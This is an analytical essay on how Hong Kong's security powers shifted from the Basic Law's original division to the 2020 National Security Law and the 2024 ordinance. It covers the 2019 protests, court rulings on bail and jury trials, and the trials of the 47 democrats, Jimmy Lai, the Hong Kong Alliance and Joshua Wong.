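The Basic Law put Hong Kong's government in charge of the police and Beijing in command of the army. It left control of security law unsettled, because it required the city to write such laws but never clearly stopped Beijing from writing them too.

### The original division

In Article 14 of the Basic Law, the National People's Congress made the central government responsible for Hong Kong's defence and the city's government responsible for public order. Troops stationed in the city "shall not interfere in the local affairs of the Region". The city's government may ask Beijing for the troops' help with public order or disaster relief "when necessary".

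China's Garrison Law of 1996 governs the troops stationed in Hong Kong. The city's first Chief Executive applied it there on the day of the handover through the Hong Kong government's *Promulgation of National Laws (No. 2) 1997* (1997). The garrison takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which commands all of China's armed forces, and the law sets no upper limit on the garrison's size. If the city asks for help with public order, the central government must approve the request and the commission must order the troops out. The troops then work under their own commander, with the powers Hong Kong law gives them, and must return to barracks as soon as they finish.

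Hong Kong's courts try soldiers for crimes they commit against residents while off duty, and military courts try them for crimes committed on duty. A resident injured by an on-duty soldier has to sue in the Supreme People's Court in Beijing, although Hong Kong law governs the compensation.

The emergency clause in Article 18 gives the central government a second way to use the army, without a request or consent from anyone in Hong Kong. If the Standing Committee declares that turmoil is beyond the local government's control, the garrison acts under whatever national laws the central government then applies in the city.

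The request procedure is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The State Council appoints the Chief Executive, who would make the request, and the Basic Law obliges the Chief Executive to carry out the central government's directives. A reluctant Chief Executive could delay the request, but Beijing could still declare an emergency.

The police, a force of about 30,000, answered to the city's government, applied Hong Kong law and were subject to Hong Kong courts, although the State Council appointed their commissioner. Residents had to take complaints about officers to the force's own complaints office. A separate council monitored that office, but the Chief Executive chose its members and it had no investigators with powers of their own.

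Article 23 requires Hong Kong to "enact laws on its own" against treason, secession, sedition, subversion and the theft of state secrets, and against certain political ties with foreign organisations. The city can therefore choose the wording, which mattered to people there because mainland courts had jailed critics of the government for subversion. The city's first attempt to pass these laws failed in 2003, and for the next two decades it relied on older laws, several of them colonial.

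### The protests of 2019

In February 2018 a Hong Kong man killed his girlfriend in Taiwan and returned home. Hong Kong could not send him back for trial because it had no extradition arrangement with Taiwan. A year later, Carrie Lam's government proposed a bill to let Hong Kong surrender suspects, case by case, to any place without such an arrangement, including mainland China. Lawyers, democrats and many business people feared that the mainland authorities could then have anyone in the city handed over. The government replied that Hong Kong's courts would check each request and that the bill excluded political offences.

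On 9 June 2019 opponents of the bill marched through the centre of the city. The organisers put the turnout at 1.03 million and the police at 240,000. For a second march a week later, the organisers claimed almost two million and the police 338,000. The police estimated the crowd at its peak, while the organisers tried to count everyone who took part, so the true totals probably lie between the two. Even the police figure for the second march is about one resident in 22.

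Between the two marches, on 12 June, crowds surrounded the Legislative Council to stop it debating the bill, and the police used tear gas and rubber bullets on them. Lam suspended the bill three days later. She announced on 4 September that she would withdraw it, and her government formally did so on 23 October. By then the protesters also wanted an independent inquiry into the police, an amnesty for people under arrest, and universal suffrage.

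The violence grew on both sides. Protesters broke into the Legislative Council on 1 July and wrecked its chamber. In the following months some of them threw petrol bombs, smashed metro stations and shops that they associated with the mainland, and beat people who challenged them. In November a man who had argued with protesters was set on fire and survived, and a 70-year-old cleaner died after a brick hit him during a street clash.

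In 2019 the police fired about 16,000 rounds of tear gas and 10,000 rubber bullets. They also shot three young protesters with live ammunition, and all three survived. On 21 July a mob in white shirts attacked passengers at Yuen Long station, and police reinforcements arrived after most of the attackers had left. On 31 August officers beat and pepper-sprayed people in a train at Prince Edward station. During the protest movement the police arrested more than 10,000 people, and prosecutors charged fewer than a third of them.

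A February 2026 white paper from China's State Council Information Office describes these months as an attempted "color revolution" by local agitators and hostile foreign forces. Its long list of protesters' crimes is mostly accurate, but its account of 2019 leaves out the size of the peaceful marches and the force the police used, so it doesn't explain why so many people were angry.

Lam refused to set up an independent inquiry and left the matter to the council that monitors police complaints. Five foreign experts whom the council had invited to advise it withdrew in December 2019 because they thought it lacked the powers and capacity for the job. The council's report, published in May 2020, found that officers had broadly followed their guidelines but had room for improvement. Local control of the police did little to help residents with complaints against them, since the same government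 commanded the force, appointed the council's members and decided whether to hold an independent inquiry.

### Why Beijing used the police and not the army

Beijing made sure people noticed the army. At the end of July 2019 the garrison released a video of soldiers practising riot control, and in August China's paramilitary police drilled in a stadium just across the border in Shenzhen. Foreign diplomats told Reuters that autumn that the garrison had more than doubled, to between 10,000 and 12,000. China called the troop movements a routine rotation.

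The soldiers came out once, on 16 November 2019, when some of them jogged out of a barracks in T-shirts and shorts and cleared bricks from a nearby road. The city's government said that it had not asked for their help and that they had volunteered. The Garrison Law requires a request before troops help with public order, so the explanation holds only if clearing a protesters' roadblock counts as community service rather than public order work. Opposition legislators objected, but they had no effective way to pursue a complaint.

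The simplest reason the army stayed in its barracks is that the police could cope without it. They never lost control of the city for more than short periods, and in late November they ended the largest confrontation, at the Polytechnic University, with a siege and mass arrests. Lam also had strong emergency powers of her own. In October she used a 1922 colonial ordinance to ban face masks at protests without consulting the legislature, and the courts eventually upheld the ban.

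Sending in troops would also have done Beijing great harm. In a recording that Reuters published in September 2019, Lam told business people that the central government had no plan to send in the army because it knew the harm would be too great, particularly to China's international standing. Soldiers firing on crowds in a financial centre would have reminded people of the killings in Beijing in 1989.

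Legal limits on using troops probably mattered less than the fact that a police force under a loyal local government gave Beijing most of what troops could have delivered. Beijing could have obtained a request for troops from a Chief Executive it had appointed, or declared an emergency without a request. The rules did make deployment slightly harder politically, since either step would have required someone to say publicly that Hong Kong's government had lost control.

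### Making the 2020 security law

In October 2019, at the height of the protests, the Communist Party's Central Committee decided to build a legal system and enforcement bodies for national security in Hong Kong. On 28 May 2020 the National People's Congress voted 2,878 to one to have its Standing Committee draft the law. The Congress also decided in advance that the law would go into Annex III.

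According to the Hong Kong law professor Simon Young (2020), the Standing Committee passed the security law on 30 June, consulted its Committee for the Basic Law and the Hong Kong government, and added the law to Annex III the same day. Lam then applied it to the city from 11 p.m. that day, under the Hong Kong government's *Promulgation of National Law 2020* (2020). Residents first saw the text when it took effect, according to the campaign group Human Rights in China.

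A week earlier, Lam had said she had not seen the complete draft. The Standing Committee did consult the city's government, as Article 18 requires, but the Congress had already made the decision and the government had learned the details late.

The Legislative Council had no part in this. The Hong Kong government's fact sheet *Law on Safeguarding National Security in Hong Kong* presents the procedure as an ordinary use of Article 18, which does allow proclamation without the legislature. Beijing says it bypassed the council because the city could not pass a security law by itself. That was a political judgment, since the government's supporters still held a majority of the seats in June 2020 and could have passed a local bill if they had stood firm, although probably only after more protests and with an election due in September.

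### Whether security lay outside Hong Kong's autonomy

The legality of the 2020 law under the Basic Law depends on whether national security was one of the "other matters outside the limits of the autonomy" of Hong Kong that Annex III may cover.

Beijing argues that it clearly had the power to pass Hong Kong's national security law itself. In the white paper, the State Council Information Office calls national security legislation by the central authorities "a common international practice without exception", and names the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. On this view, Article 23 was a special arrangement that showed trust in the city by giving it the task of legislating, and delegating that task did not remove Beijing's power to do it, especially after Hong Kong had failed to do so for 23 years.

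Critics point to Article 23, which tells Hong Kong to make certain laws "on its own." Legal experts cited in *Broken Promise*, a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, read that phrase as barring Beijing from legislating on those matters. The Hong Kong Bar Association made a similar argument in May 2020. On this reading, making these laws is part of Hong Kong's autonomy, so Beijing cannot impose them through Annex III.

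The phrase "on its own" does not clearly settle the matter. Article 13 authorises Hong Kong to conduct some external affairs "on its own", but Beijing still controls foreign affairs. Article 158 uses the same words about the courts' power to interpret provisions within the city's autonomy, but the Standing Committee has always claimed that it can interpret those provisions too. Beijing could fairly argue that the drafters used the phrase for powers it had delegated.

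Article 23 and the 2020 law both cover secession and subversion. Only the law covers terrorism, and its offence of collusion with foreign forces goes further than Article 23 does. The critics' case is strong on secession and subversion but weaker on terrorism and collusion.

A better objection is that Beijing never declared a state of emergency under Article 18. According to the white paper, by 2020 the city's government "could no longer effectively control the situation", which is almost exactly the article's condition for declaring one. An emergency would at least have implied a return to normal, whereas the 2020 law is permanent. Beijing's defenders can answer that an emergency would have been harsher, because it would have let the central government bring in mainland law wholesale. That is probably right, and it supports the policy, but it does not show that Annex III was the proper place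 for the law.

The claim that Hong Kong was "almost defenseless" also needs qualifying. The city already had laws against treason, sedition and rioting, and its courts had sent rioters to prison for years. In 2018 the government banned a small pro-independence party on national security grounds, which the white paper lists among the earlier responses. But Hong Kong had no offences of secession or subversion, and no specialist security police.

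On balance, the critics' reading of Article 23 is more natural, since telling Hong Kong to legislate on its own would be an odd way to let someone else write the law. But the Standing Committee decides what belongs in Annex III and has the final say on what Article 23 means. In February 2021 the city's highest court held that it could not review whether the national security law complied with the Basic Law.

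### What the law set up

*The Law of the People's Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020, the Hong Kong government's official English translation) has 66 articles and creates four offences: secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign or external forces. Each carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

The National Security Law defines its offences broadly. A person can commit secession without using or threatening force. Subversion includes "seriously interfering in" the lawful work of the Hong Kong government by any "unlawful means", and prosecutors used it against the organisers and candidates of the 2020 primaries. Collusion includes asking a foreign country to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China. Article 38 extends the law to people who are not Hong Kong residents and act outside the city, so a Canadian who lobbied parliament in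 Ottawa for sanctions could in principle commit a crime under it.

The law also promises to protect human rights, including the freedoms in the international covenants, and keeps the presumption of innocence. It does not apply to acts committed before it came into force. Judges' ability to use these clauses depended on the rest of the law, which changed who investigates, who prosecutes and who can object.

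The Committee for Safeguarding National Security makes policy and coordinates major operations. Its members are the Chief Executive and nine senior officials, including the police commissioner and the justice secretary. It answers to the central government, which also names an adviser to sit in on its meetings. According to Human Rights Watch, the current adviser is Zhou Ji, the head of Beijing's Liaison Office. Article 14 of the National Security Law keeps the committee's information secret and bars courts from reviewing its decisions.

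Before 2020, a resident could ask a judge to quash almost any decision by a Hong Kong official. Courts cannot review any decision by the national security committee, including those that affect elections and the choice of defence lawyers.

The central government opened its Office for Safeguarding National Security in Hong Kong on 8 July 2020. Mainland security agencies staff the office, and Beijing funds it. It gathers intelligence and oversees and guides the city's own security work. Article 52 of the national security law requires it to work closely with the garrison. On 1 July, the garrison had declared its support for the law and said it would carry out the central authorities' decisions, according to CGTN's *PLA HK garrison voices firm support for HKSAR national security law* (2020).

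Article 50 requires the office's staff to obey Hong Kong law, but Article 60 puts their official acts outside Hong Kong's jurisdiction. Local police may not search or detain staff on duty, or search their vehicles. On a strict reading, the immunity covers only acts "in accordance with this Law", so an unlawful detention would fall outside it. But the Standing Committee has the power to interpret the law and could override a judge who applied that reading. Mainland bodies supervise the staff, and no local court clearly has the power to hear a resident's complaint against them.

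This goes well beyond the arrangement for the army, whose members Hong Kong's courts can try for some crimes. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 22 of the Basic Law, which requires central government departments to get the city's consent before setting up offices there and requires those offices to obey its laws.

**Mainland trials.** Under Article 55, the office can take over a case if foreign involvement makes it too complex for Hong Kong, if the city's government cannot enforce the law effectively, or if there is a major and imminent threat to national security. Either the city's government or the office can make the request, and the central government must approve it. China's top prosecuting body then chooses the prosecutors, the Supreme People's Court chooses the trial court, and mainland criminal procedure applies.

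Lam's extradition bill, which started the 2019 protests, would at least have required a hearing in a Hong Kong court before anyone was sent to the mainland for trial. Article 55 of the national security law does not mention one. The office is not known to have used its power to take over cases, and the white paper cites Beijing's willingness to leave the vast majority of them to Hong Kong as a sign of "great trust". The power may still influence local officials and judges, who know that a case they handle badly could be taken from them.

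A new department of the Hong Kong police does most of the national security work. The Chief Executive appoints its head after asking for the mainland office's written opinion. Several of the usual checks do not apply to its cases.

| Matter | Ordinary rule in Hong Kong | Rule under the 2020 security law |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a suspect's phone | A judge authorises it | The Chief Executive approves it |
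| Choosing prosecutors | The Department of Justice decides | The committee must consent |
| Recruiting staff | Public servants are normally permanent residents | The police department may hire specialists from outside the city |
| Spending | The Legislative Council approves it | The Financial Secretary sets money aside with the Chief Executive's approval and reports once a year |

Human Rights Watch reports that the government added HK$5 billion to the security fund in May 2026, bringing the total to HK$18 billion (about US$2.3 billion), and that there is no public information on how it spends the money. Before 2020, legislators could have refused to fund a police unit they distrusted.

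Article 62 of the national security law gives it priority over local law, including Hong Kong's rules on bail, if the two conflict. The Standing Committee, which wrote the security law, also has the power to interpret it under Article 65, so it can decide whether there is a conflict.

### The 2024 ordinance and the rules since

The 2020 law required Hong Kong to finish its own legislation under Article 23. In January 2024 the city's government began a one-month public consultation, and later said that almost 99 per cent of submissions were supportive. The Legislative Council received the bill on 8 March and passed it unanimously on 19 March. The 2024 security ordinance took effect four days later. The government had failed to pass Article 23 legislation in 2003, when there were mass protests and legislators could still withdraw their support.

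The ordinance covers treason, insurrection, sabotage, espionage and the theft of state secrets. It also raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if the offender worked with an external force. With a court's permission, police can hold a suspect for up to 16 days before charging them, up from 48 hours. Britain has a similar limit of 14 days in terrorism cases. The definition of a state secret is more unusual for a common-law city, because it can include information about economic and social development.

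Hong Kong had enacted the ordinance "on its own", as Article 23 requires, in the sense that its officials drafted it and its legislators voted for it. But nobody who opposed the bill in principle could have won a seat in that legislature.

Since then the government has mostly made rules without introducing a bill. In May 2025 it issued two pieces of subsidiary legislation, which officials make under powers in an existing law. One obliges officials to help the mainland office and punishes people who obstruct it or disclose its investigations. The other declares the office's premises prohibited places. Both took effect on the day they were published, and the legislature could review them only afterwards.

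In March 2026 the government used the 2020 law to give police the power to demand suspects' device passwords, according to Human Rights Watch. The law lets the Chief Executive and the committee write rules for police investigations together. British police have had a comparable power since 2007, and a person who refuses can go to prison. Hong Kong's version differs because the officials who direct the investigations also wrote the rule.

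A rule from June 2026 may matter more. Human Rights Watch says that the government used subsidiary legislation to let the Chief Executive designate any criminal act as a national security case. *Hong Kong's 'sound of silence'* (Vincent, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, gives much the same description. The 2020 law already let the Chief Executive issue a certificate, binding on the courts, on whether an act involved national security if the question came up in a trial. If the new power is as broad as these accounts suggest, the Chief Executive's decision could deprive a person charged with an ordinary offence of the normal rules on bail and judges.

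### Order restored, or fear

The Chinese and Hong Kong governments judge the security laws by their results. On the 2020 law's sixth anniversary, the Hong Kong government called it a "watershed moment" in the move from chaos to order, according to Xinhua's *National security law in Hong Kong provides solid institutional safeguards* (2026). The white paper lists what followed: an economy that grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, the world's largest total for new share listings that year, and nearly 50 million visitors. Many residents were surely glad to see an end to burning barricades and closed metro stations.

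The 2020 law only partly explains why the protests ended. Large protests had mostly stopped months before it took effect, after the mass arrests of November 2019 and the arrival of the pandemic, which led the government to ban gatherings of more than four people in March 2020. In *The Practice of Safeguarding National Security in Hong Kong*, a commentary on the white paper, the law professor Backer (2026) says Covid collapsed the unrest, not the authorities' own forces. The law better explains why the protests did not return when the pandemic rules ended.

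Backer recalls that in May 2020 Vice-Premier Han Zheng told Hong Kong delegates the national security law would target only "a small group of people". The white paper reports that by January 2026 prosecutors had charged 98 people under the 2020 law and courts had convicted 78 of them. It also reports that national security cases made up less than 0.2 per cent of all criminal cases over five years.

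These figures give some support to Han's assurance, but they exclude people charged only with sedition or under the 2024 ordinance. More importantly, 47 of the 98 were organisers and candidates of the opposition primaries. A government can remove an opposition by prosecuting only its leaders, and cases are also likely to be few where most people have stopped taking risks.

Human Rights Watch argues that the authorities are punishing increasingly minor acts by ordinary people. In *Hong Kong Silences Remembrance of Police Abuses* (2026), it says that laying flowers or reporting the news can lead to prison, and that police increasingly keep national security arrests secret, which makes official totals harder to check. Vincent's interviews are consistent with this. An activist who asked him to use only her initial said that some people criticised the government on Facebook without consequences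 while others with fewer than 100 followers went to jail. She added, "I don't know the red line." Vincent also saw plainclothes men follow her across the city on 1 July. The police told NPR that they act according to the law and deploy officers in response to threats to public safety and national security.

Beijing's supporters compare the laws with those of other countries. Wang Zhenmin, a former senior official in Beijing's Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, said in July 2026 that they were less stringent than those of the United States, Britain and Singapore (Matthew Cheng, South China Morning Post, 2026). He has a case on some individual powers, as the British rules on detention and passwords show, but the comparison is much weaker on oversight. Judges can review a British minister's security decisions and voters can remove the minister, but neither check applies to Hong Kong's security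 committee.

Wang also said of the city's security legislation that "we cannot put a full stop on it". Human Rights Watch makes the same point as a criticism, saying the authorities now treat national security as a standing principle of administration and no longer as an exceptional response to 2019. The government's own statements support this. On 3 December 2026 its Security Bureau warned of "soft resistance", which it said included distorting facts to smear the authorities and exploiting disasters to sow division, according to The Standard.

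The mention of disasters followed the housing estate fire of November 2025. Local media reported that national security police had arrested a student who had started a petition for an independent inquiry. A few days later, the Chief Executive announced an inquiry under a judge.

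## What the courts could protect after 2020

The 2020 security law left nearly all national security trials in Hong Kong's own courts, under judges who were trained in the common law and kept their tenure. But those judges cannot strike the law down, as the city's highest court ruled in a bail case within eight months of the law taking effect.

### The bail ruling of February 2021

Prosecutors charged the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai with collusion in December 2020. A High Court judge released him on bail, but the prosecution appealed, and on 31 December he went back into custody, where he has remained.

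The Court of Final Appeal ruled for the prosecution on 9 February 2021. According to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's summary of the judgment, *HKSAR v Lai Chee Ying*, the five judges held that they could not review the security law for conflict with the Basic Law or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They relied on the court's 1999 "clarification" that it could not question Beijing's acts if they accorded with the Basic Law. They accepted that the security law met this condition because Beijing had used the Article 18 procedure on the basis that national security lay outside Hong Kong's autonomy. In doing so, they accepted Beijing's position in the dispute over Article 23.

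Hong Kong Watch's *Denial of bail to Jimmy Lai marks a 'legal watershed'* criticised the ruling. The judges probably had little practical choice, since the Standing Committee could have overridden a contrary ruling within days. But after the ruling, a defendant could no longer use the Basic Law to challenge the security law itself, only to argue about how a court should interpret it.

The court did use the Basic Law to interpret the security law's bail rule. Normally a Hong Kong judge grants bail unless there are substantial grounds to believe that the defendant will abscond, reoffend or interfere with witnesses. Article 42 of the security law reverses this by requiring the judge to refuse bail unless there are sufficient grounds to believe that the defendant "will not continue to commit acts endangering national security". The court held that such "acts" had to be crimes, so a judge could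 not refuse bail because a defendant might go on criticising the government lawfully. It also let judges take bail conditions into account and put no burden of proof on either side.

That reading made some difference. In 2021 High Court judges applied the stricter test to two of the democrats charged over the 2020 primaries and released them, according to Hong Kong Department of Justice summaries. Most of their co-defendants stayed in jail, many for more than three years and eight months before sentencing. Late in 2021 the highest court extended the test to the colonial-era offence of sedition, in the case of a speech therapist whose union had published children's books about sheep and wolves.

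### Who tries a security case

Under Article 44 of the security law, the Chief Executive designates the judges who may hear national security cases, for one year at a time. A judge who has said or done anything that endangers national security is ineligible. The government does not publish the list. Officials defend the system on the grounds that everyone on the list is already a judge and that the judiciary assigns judges to particular trials. The government therefore cannot pick the judge for a particular defendant, but the Chief Executive, whose government brings the prosecutions, can leave a judge off the next year's list without giving a reason.

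Trials for serious crimes in the High Court normally have a jury. Under Article 46 of the National Security Law, the Secretary for Justice can order a trial by three judges instead, for reasons that include the protection of state secrets, the involvement of foreign factors, and the safety of jurors and their families. Tong Ying-kit, the first person tried under the law, had ridden a motorcycle carrying a protest flag into a group of police officers on 1 July 2020. He asked the courts to review the order that denied him a jury.

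The Court of Appeal rejected Tong's case in June 2021, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Tong Ying Kit v Secretary for Justice*. It held that the Secretary's order for a trial without a jury was a prosecution decision, which courts could review only for dishonesty, bad faith or exceptional circumstances, and that a defendant had no right to a hearing before the Secretary made it. Tong had argued that the Basic Law promised to maintain jury trial. The judges assumed that the security law was consistent with the Basic Law, the point Tong would have had to disprove, and concluded that the two could not conflict. Three judges later convicted him and sentenced him to nine years.

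Britain has a similar rule for Northern Ireland, where a prosecutor can certify a trial without a jury and courts can review the certificate on almost the same narrow grounds. Only a small fraction of serious cases there are now tried this way. In Hong Kong, no jury appears to have tried anyone for an offence under the 2020 law. Britain's March 2026 report on the city recorded seven acquittals in the terrorism trial, which did have a jury.

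Lai also challenged the Committee for Safeguarding National Security's role in keeping out his British barrister, and the High Court ruled against him in 2023. According to Bernacchi Chambers' *Lai Chee Ying v Secretary for Justice*, the court held that only the central government supervises the committee and that the city's courts have "no training or expertise" in its work.

### The 47 democrats

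| Defendants | Offence | Result | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 organisers and candidates of the 2020 primaries | Conspiracy to commit subversion | 31 pleaded guilty; judges convicted 14 and acquitted two in May 2024 | 4 years 2 months to 10 years |
| Jimmy Lai | Two conspiracies to collude with foreign forces, one to publish seditious material | Convicted December 2025 | 20 years |
| Three leaders of the Hong Kong Alliance | Inciting subversion | One pleaded guilty; judges convicted two in August 2026 | 5 years 2 months to 7 years 3 months |
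| Joshua Wong | Conspiracy to collude with foreign forces | Pleaded guilty September 2026 | 10 years, on top of 4 years 8 months as one of the 47 |

The central issue in the primaries case was the plan to win a majority and reject the budget until the Chief Executive resigned. The trial judges called the law professor Benny Tai the mastermind and reduced his 15-year sentence to ten years because he pleaded guilty, Kelly Ho (2024) reported in *Forty-five Hong Kong pro-democracy activists jailed up to 10 years*. Four defendants testified for the prosecution, including the former district councillor Andrew Chiu, whose sentence was halved.

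Subversion under the security law requires force or other "unlawful means". Nobody had planned violence, so the prosecution had to show that voting down a budget could count as unlawful means. The defence argued that the Basic Law allows legislators to reject a budget and sets out what happens if they do it twice. The trial judges held that unlawful means need not be criminal in themselves. On 23 February 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed, ruling that a plan to veto budgets whatever their content was "clearly an abuse of the power", according to The Straits Times' *Court upholds jailing of 12 activists in 'Hong Kong 47' subversion case*. The court described the plan as a "constitutional mass destruction weapon", a phrase from Tai's writing.

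The defence's reading of the Basic Law was more natural. The Basic Law's procedure for a twice-rejected budget makes sense only if legislators may sometimes reject a budget twice, and oppositions in many countries bring down governments by rejecting their budgets. The prosecution's best evidence was Tai's published ten-step plan, which went well beyond a change of Chief Executive and ended with mutual destruction and foreign sanctions on the Communist Party. Many of the candidates had not endorsed all ten steps.

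The judges could have reached a different result under the security law. Common-law courts traditionally read an unclear criminal offence in the defendant's favour, and "unlawful means" could have been read to cover only acts that were already crimes. Their inability to review the statute therefore explains less of this case than it may seem to.

The judges weighed the evidence against each defendant and acquitted two, the barrister Lawrence Lau and the social worker Lee Yue-shun. The government appealed Lau's acquittal, but the Court of Appeal upheld it because he had never openly and directly advocated vetoing the budget. By then, 18 of the 45 people convicted had served their sentences and left prison.

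Eleven of the others are still trying to overturn their convictions. On 10 August 2026, the Court of Appeal cleared the way for them to approach the highest court, according to biglychee's *In the courts* (2026), a post on a Hong Kong blog. The Court of Final Appeal will hear their application for permission to appeal on 10 December, according to The Witness' *47人案｜11被告申請終極上訴許可 終院排期12.10聆訊* (2026), a report by a Hong Kong court-news site. An appeal would be the court's first full look at subversion. Even if the eleven won, the Standing Committee could interpret the security law differently for later cases.

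### Jimmy Lai

Lai founded *Apple Daily*, the city's best-known opposition newspaper, which closed in June 2021 after police raided it and the government froze its assets. Prosecutors accused him of using the paper and his contacts abroad to seek sanctions against Hong Kong and China. The evidence included his articles, interviews and messages, as well as testimony from former colleagues who had pleaded guilty. Lai testified that he had stopped calling for sanctions once the security law took effect, but the three designated judges did not believe him.

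On 9 February 2026 the court sentenced Jimmy Lai, 78, to 20 years in prison, finding that he was "no doubt the mastermind of all three conspiracies", according to The Straits Times' *China hails HK tycoon Jimmy Lai's 20-year jail term*. The Hong Kong government stressed that the court had classed the collusion offences as "grave" and had considered the city's fragile state when Lai committed them. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the verdict should be quashed. His office warned that the collusion offence could cover legitimate work by journalists and civil society groups, as Global Voices' *Hong Kong media tycoon Jimmy Lai receives a 20-year jail sentence* (2026) reported.

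Hong Kong's government and Beijing say the case has nothing to do with press freedom. Many countries would prosecute a publisher who secretly worked with a foreign power to harm the state. But asking a foreign parliament to sanction officials is ordinary lobbying in most democracies, and Lai did much of his before it was a crime in Hong Kong. The sedition charge was directly about what the newspaper published.

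Lai did not appeal. In his other major case, a court sentenced him in 2022 to five years and nine months for fraud because a private company of his had used office space at the newspaper's headquarters in breach of the lease. The Court of Appeal overturned that conviction in 2026. The government is now asking the High Court to confiscate more than HK$120 million (about US$15 million) of his assets, including his bail money and the HK$2 million fine from the fraud case, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026). Government lawyers say this would cut off a source of funds for further offences. Lai's lawyer, Robert Pang, argued that it would be an extra punishment and went beyond the security rules. The judges put off their decision for up to six months, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed*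 (2026).

### The Hong Kong Alliance and Joshua Wong

Every year from 1990 to 2019, the Hong Kong Alliance held a candlelight vigil for the people Chinese soldiers killed in Beijing on 4 June 1989. One of the Alliance's stated goals was to end one-party dictatorship in China, and Hong Kong's governments let it campaign for that goal for three decades.

Prosecutors charged the Hong Kong Alliance and three of its leaders with inciting subversion between 1 July 2020 and 8 September 2021. The "unlawful means" were ending the Communist Party's leadership in violation of China's constitution, according to Chen's *'Hong Kong Alliance' fined HK$1.5m, three former leaders jailed* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Three designated judges accepted this after a 24-day trial. On 11 September 2026 they sentenced the barrister Chow Hang-tung, who had defended herself, to seven years and three months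 and Lee Cheuk-yan to seven years. They sentenced Albert Ho, who had pleaded guilty, to five years and two months and fined the disbanded group HK$1.5 million, according to The Standard's *Former leaders of defunct Hong Kong Alliance jailed* (2026).

According to The Standard's *Central govt agencies in HK firmly back subversion sentences* (2026), Beijing's Liaison Office argued that Hong Kong, as a local region, has a constitutional duty to uphold the national system, and that the defendants had persisted after the law took effect. The clause that makes Party leadership the "defining feature" of Chinese socialism entered the constitution's articles only in 2018, long after the Alliance adopted its slogan. Hong Kong was supposed to have a different system, and if a peaceful call to end the Party's leadership is incitement to subversion, its residents have lost a freedom that clearly separated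 them from people on the mainland.

Joshua Wong's case shows how much can depend on one finding by a judge. He admitted conspiring with the exiled activist Nathan Law between 1 July and 23 November 2020 to request foreign sanctions. Most of his lobbying had taken place before the law took effect, and the judge, William Tam, insisted that he was not punishing Wong for that earlier lobbying or for his political beliefs. The Hong Kong blog post *Joshua Wong's latest sentence* (2026), by biglychee, quotes a list of what Wong himself did during the conspiracy, compiled from the judgment by the American lawyer Samuel Bickett, a critic of the government. According to the list, Wong reshared posts by Law, including one about testifying to a US congressional committee, and told a radio station that people overseas should keep speaking about Hong Kong.

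A conspiracy is an agreement, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that each later act was a crime, only that the agreement continued, which explains how such thin conduct could support the charge. Human Rights Watch says the prosecution cited reposts of Law's calls for sanctions, but none of Wong's own articles and interviews from the period directly asked for them. China's Foreign Ministry pointed to "overwhelming facts and evidence" and to his guilty plea, according to Global Times' *HK secessionist Joshua Wong jailed for 10 years over foreign collusion* (2026).

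Foreign collusion normally carries three to ten years, but the minimum is ten if the offence is "of a grave nature", as Tam found it was. A guilty plea usually takes a third off a sentence but cannot take it below the minimum, so Wong's plea did not shorten his sentence. Two months of the new sentence run alongside the old one, which was due to end in January 2027. He faces prison until late 2036. The public learned the details of the accusation only when he pleaded guilty, because a 2024 change to the law lets courts keep reporting restrictions on preliminary hearings in security cases.

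### Totals

The city's Security Bureau has a higher case count than Beijing's white paper because it includes sedition, offences under the 2024 ordinance and other offences it considers a danger to national security. By mid-2025 it had recorded roughly 330 arrests and 165 convictions. Some of the other cases were still awaiting trial, and police had released many suspects without charge.

Acquittals in security trials without a jury have been very rare. High conviction rates are common elsewhere too, because most defendants plead guilty. But in Hong Kong's security cases, defendants who cannot get bail may spend years in jail before trial, and they can normally expect a third off their sentence if they plead guilty. A guilty plea under those conditions is weaker evidence that the accusation was sound. The 2024 ordinance also made early release for good behaviour unlikely for security prisoners,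 including those already serving their sentences.

### The overseas judges

The Court of Final Appeal had about 14 overseas judges on its list when the security law took effect, mostly retired judges from Britain and Australia. One of them usually sits on each case, but none sat in the 2021 bail case. By mid-2025 the list had shrunk by about half.

James Spigelman of Australia resigned in September 2020, citing the content of the security law. In March 2022 Lord Reed and Lord Hodge, then the two most senior judges of the UK Supreme Court, resigned together. Reed said they could not continue without appearing to endorse an administration that had departed from values of political freedom and free expression. The Hong Kong government expressed regret and denied that it had departed from those values.

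The sharpest criticism came from Lord Sumption, who left the court in June 2024, a week after the verdicts against the 47. He wrote in the *Financial Times* that Hong Kong was "slowly becoming a totalitarian state" and that the rule of law was badly compromised on any matter the government felt strongly about. He blamed the security laws, the Standing Committee's power to override judgments and a political mood that judges needed unusual courage to resist. Lord Collins, who resigned at the same time because of the political situation, said he had full confidence in the court and the independence of its members.

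The government denied that its courts were under political pressure. John Lee, the Chief Executive, replied that judges were experts in law, not politics, and accused British politicians of using British judges as a weapon against China. Chief Justice Andrew Cheung acknowledged in January 2025 that "geopolitical headwinds" had made it harder to recruit overseas judges, but said the judiciary remained independent. A few months later Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia, resigned as an overseas judge. He called the role "increasingly anachronistic and arguably cosmetic" and defended the integrity of the permanent judges.

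Others have stayed, including Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, who said he wanted to support his colleagues. Whether they left or stayed, few of these judges accused their local colleagues of taking orders, and most of their objections were to the laws those colleagues had to apply. An honest judge may still have to convict under a bad statute, but the primaries judgment suggests that Sumption was right to worry about judges' choices as well.

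### Same-sex partnerships

Jimmy Sham, an activist who had married a man in New York, brought the best-known rights case since 2020 outside national security. He was in jail as one of the 47 when the Court of Final Appeal ruled on 5 September 2023. The court unanimously refused to recognise same-sex marriage. But it held, by three votes to two, that the government was violating its duty to give same-sex couples some other legal recognition, as India Today NE's *Hong Kong's top court rules in favour of same-sex partnerships* reported. The government had until 27 October 2025 to comply.

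In July 2025 the government introduced a narrow bill that would let couples register in Hong Kong only if they had already registered a partnership abroad. It would give them rights mainly over medical decisions and arrangements after a partner's death. The legislature rejected even this on 10 September, by 71 votes to 14 with one abstention. Opponents said it would undermine traditional marriage. It was the first government bill the vetted legislature had rejected.

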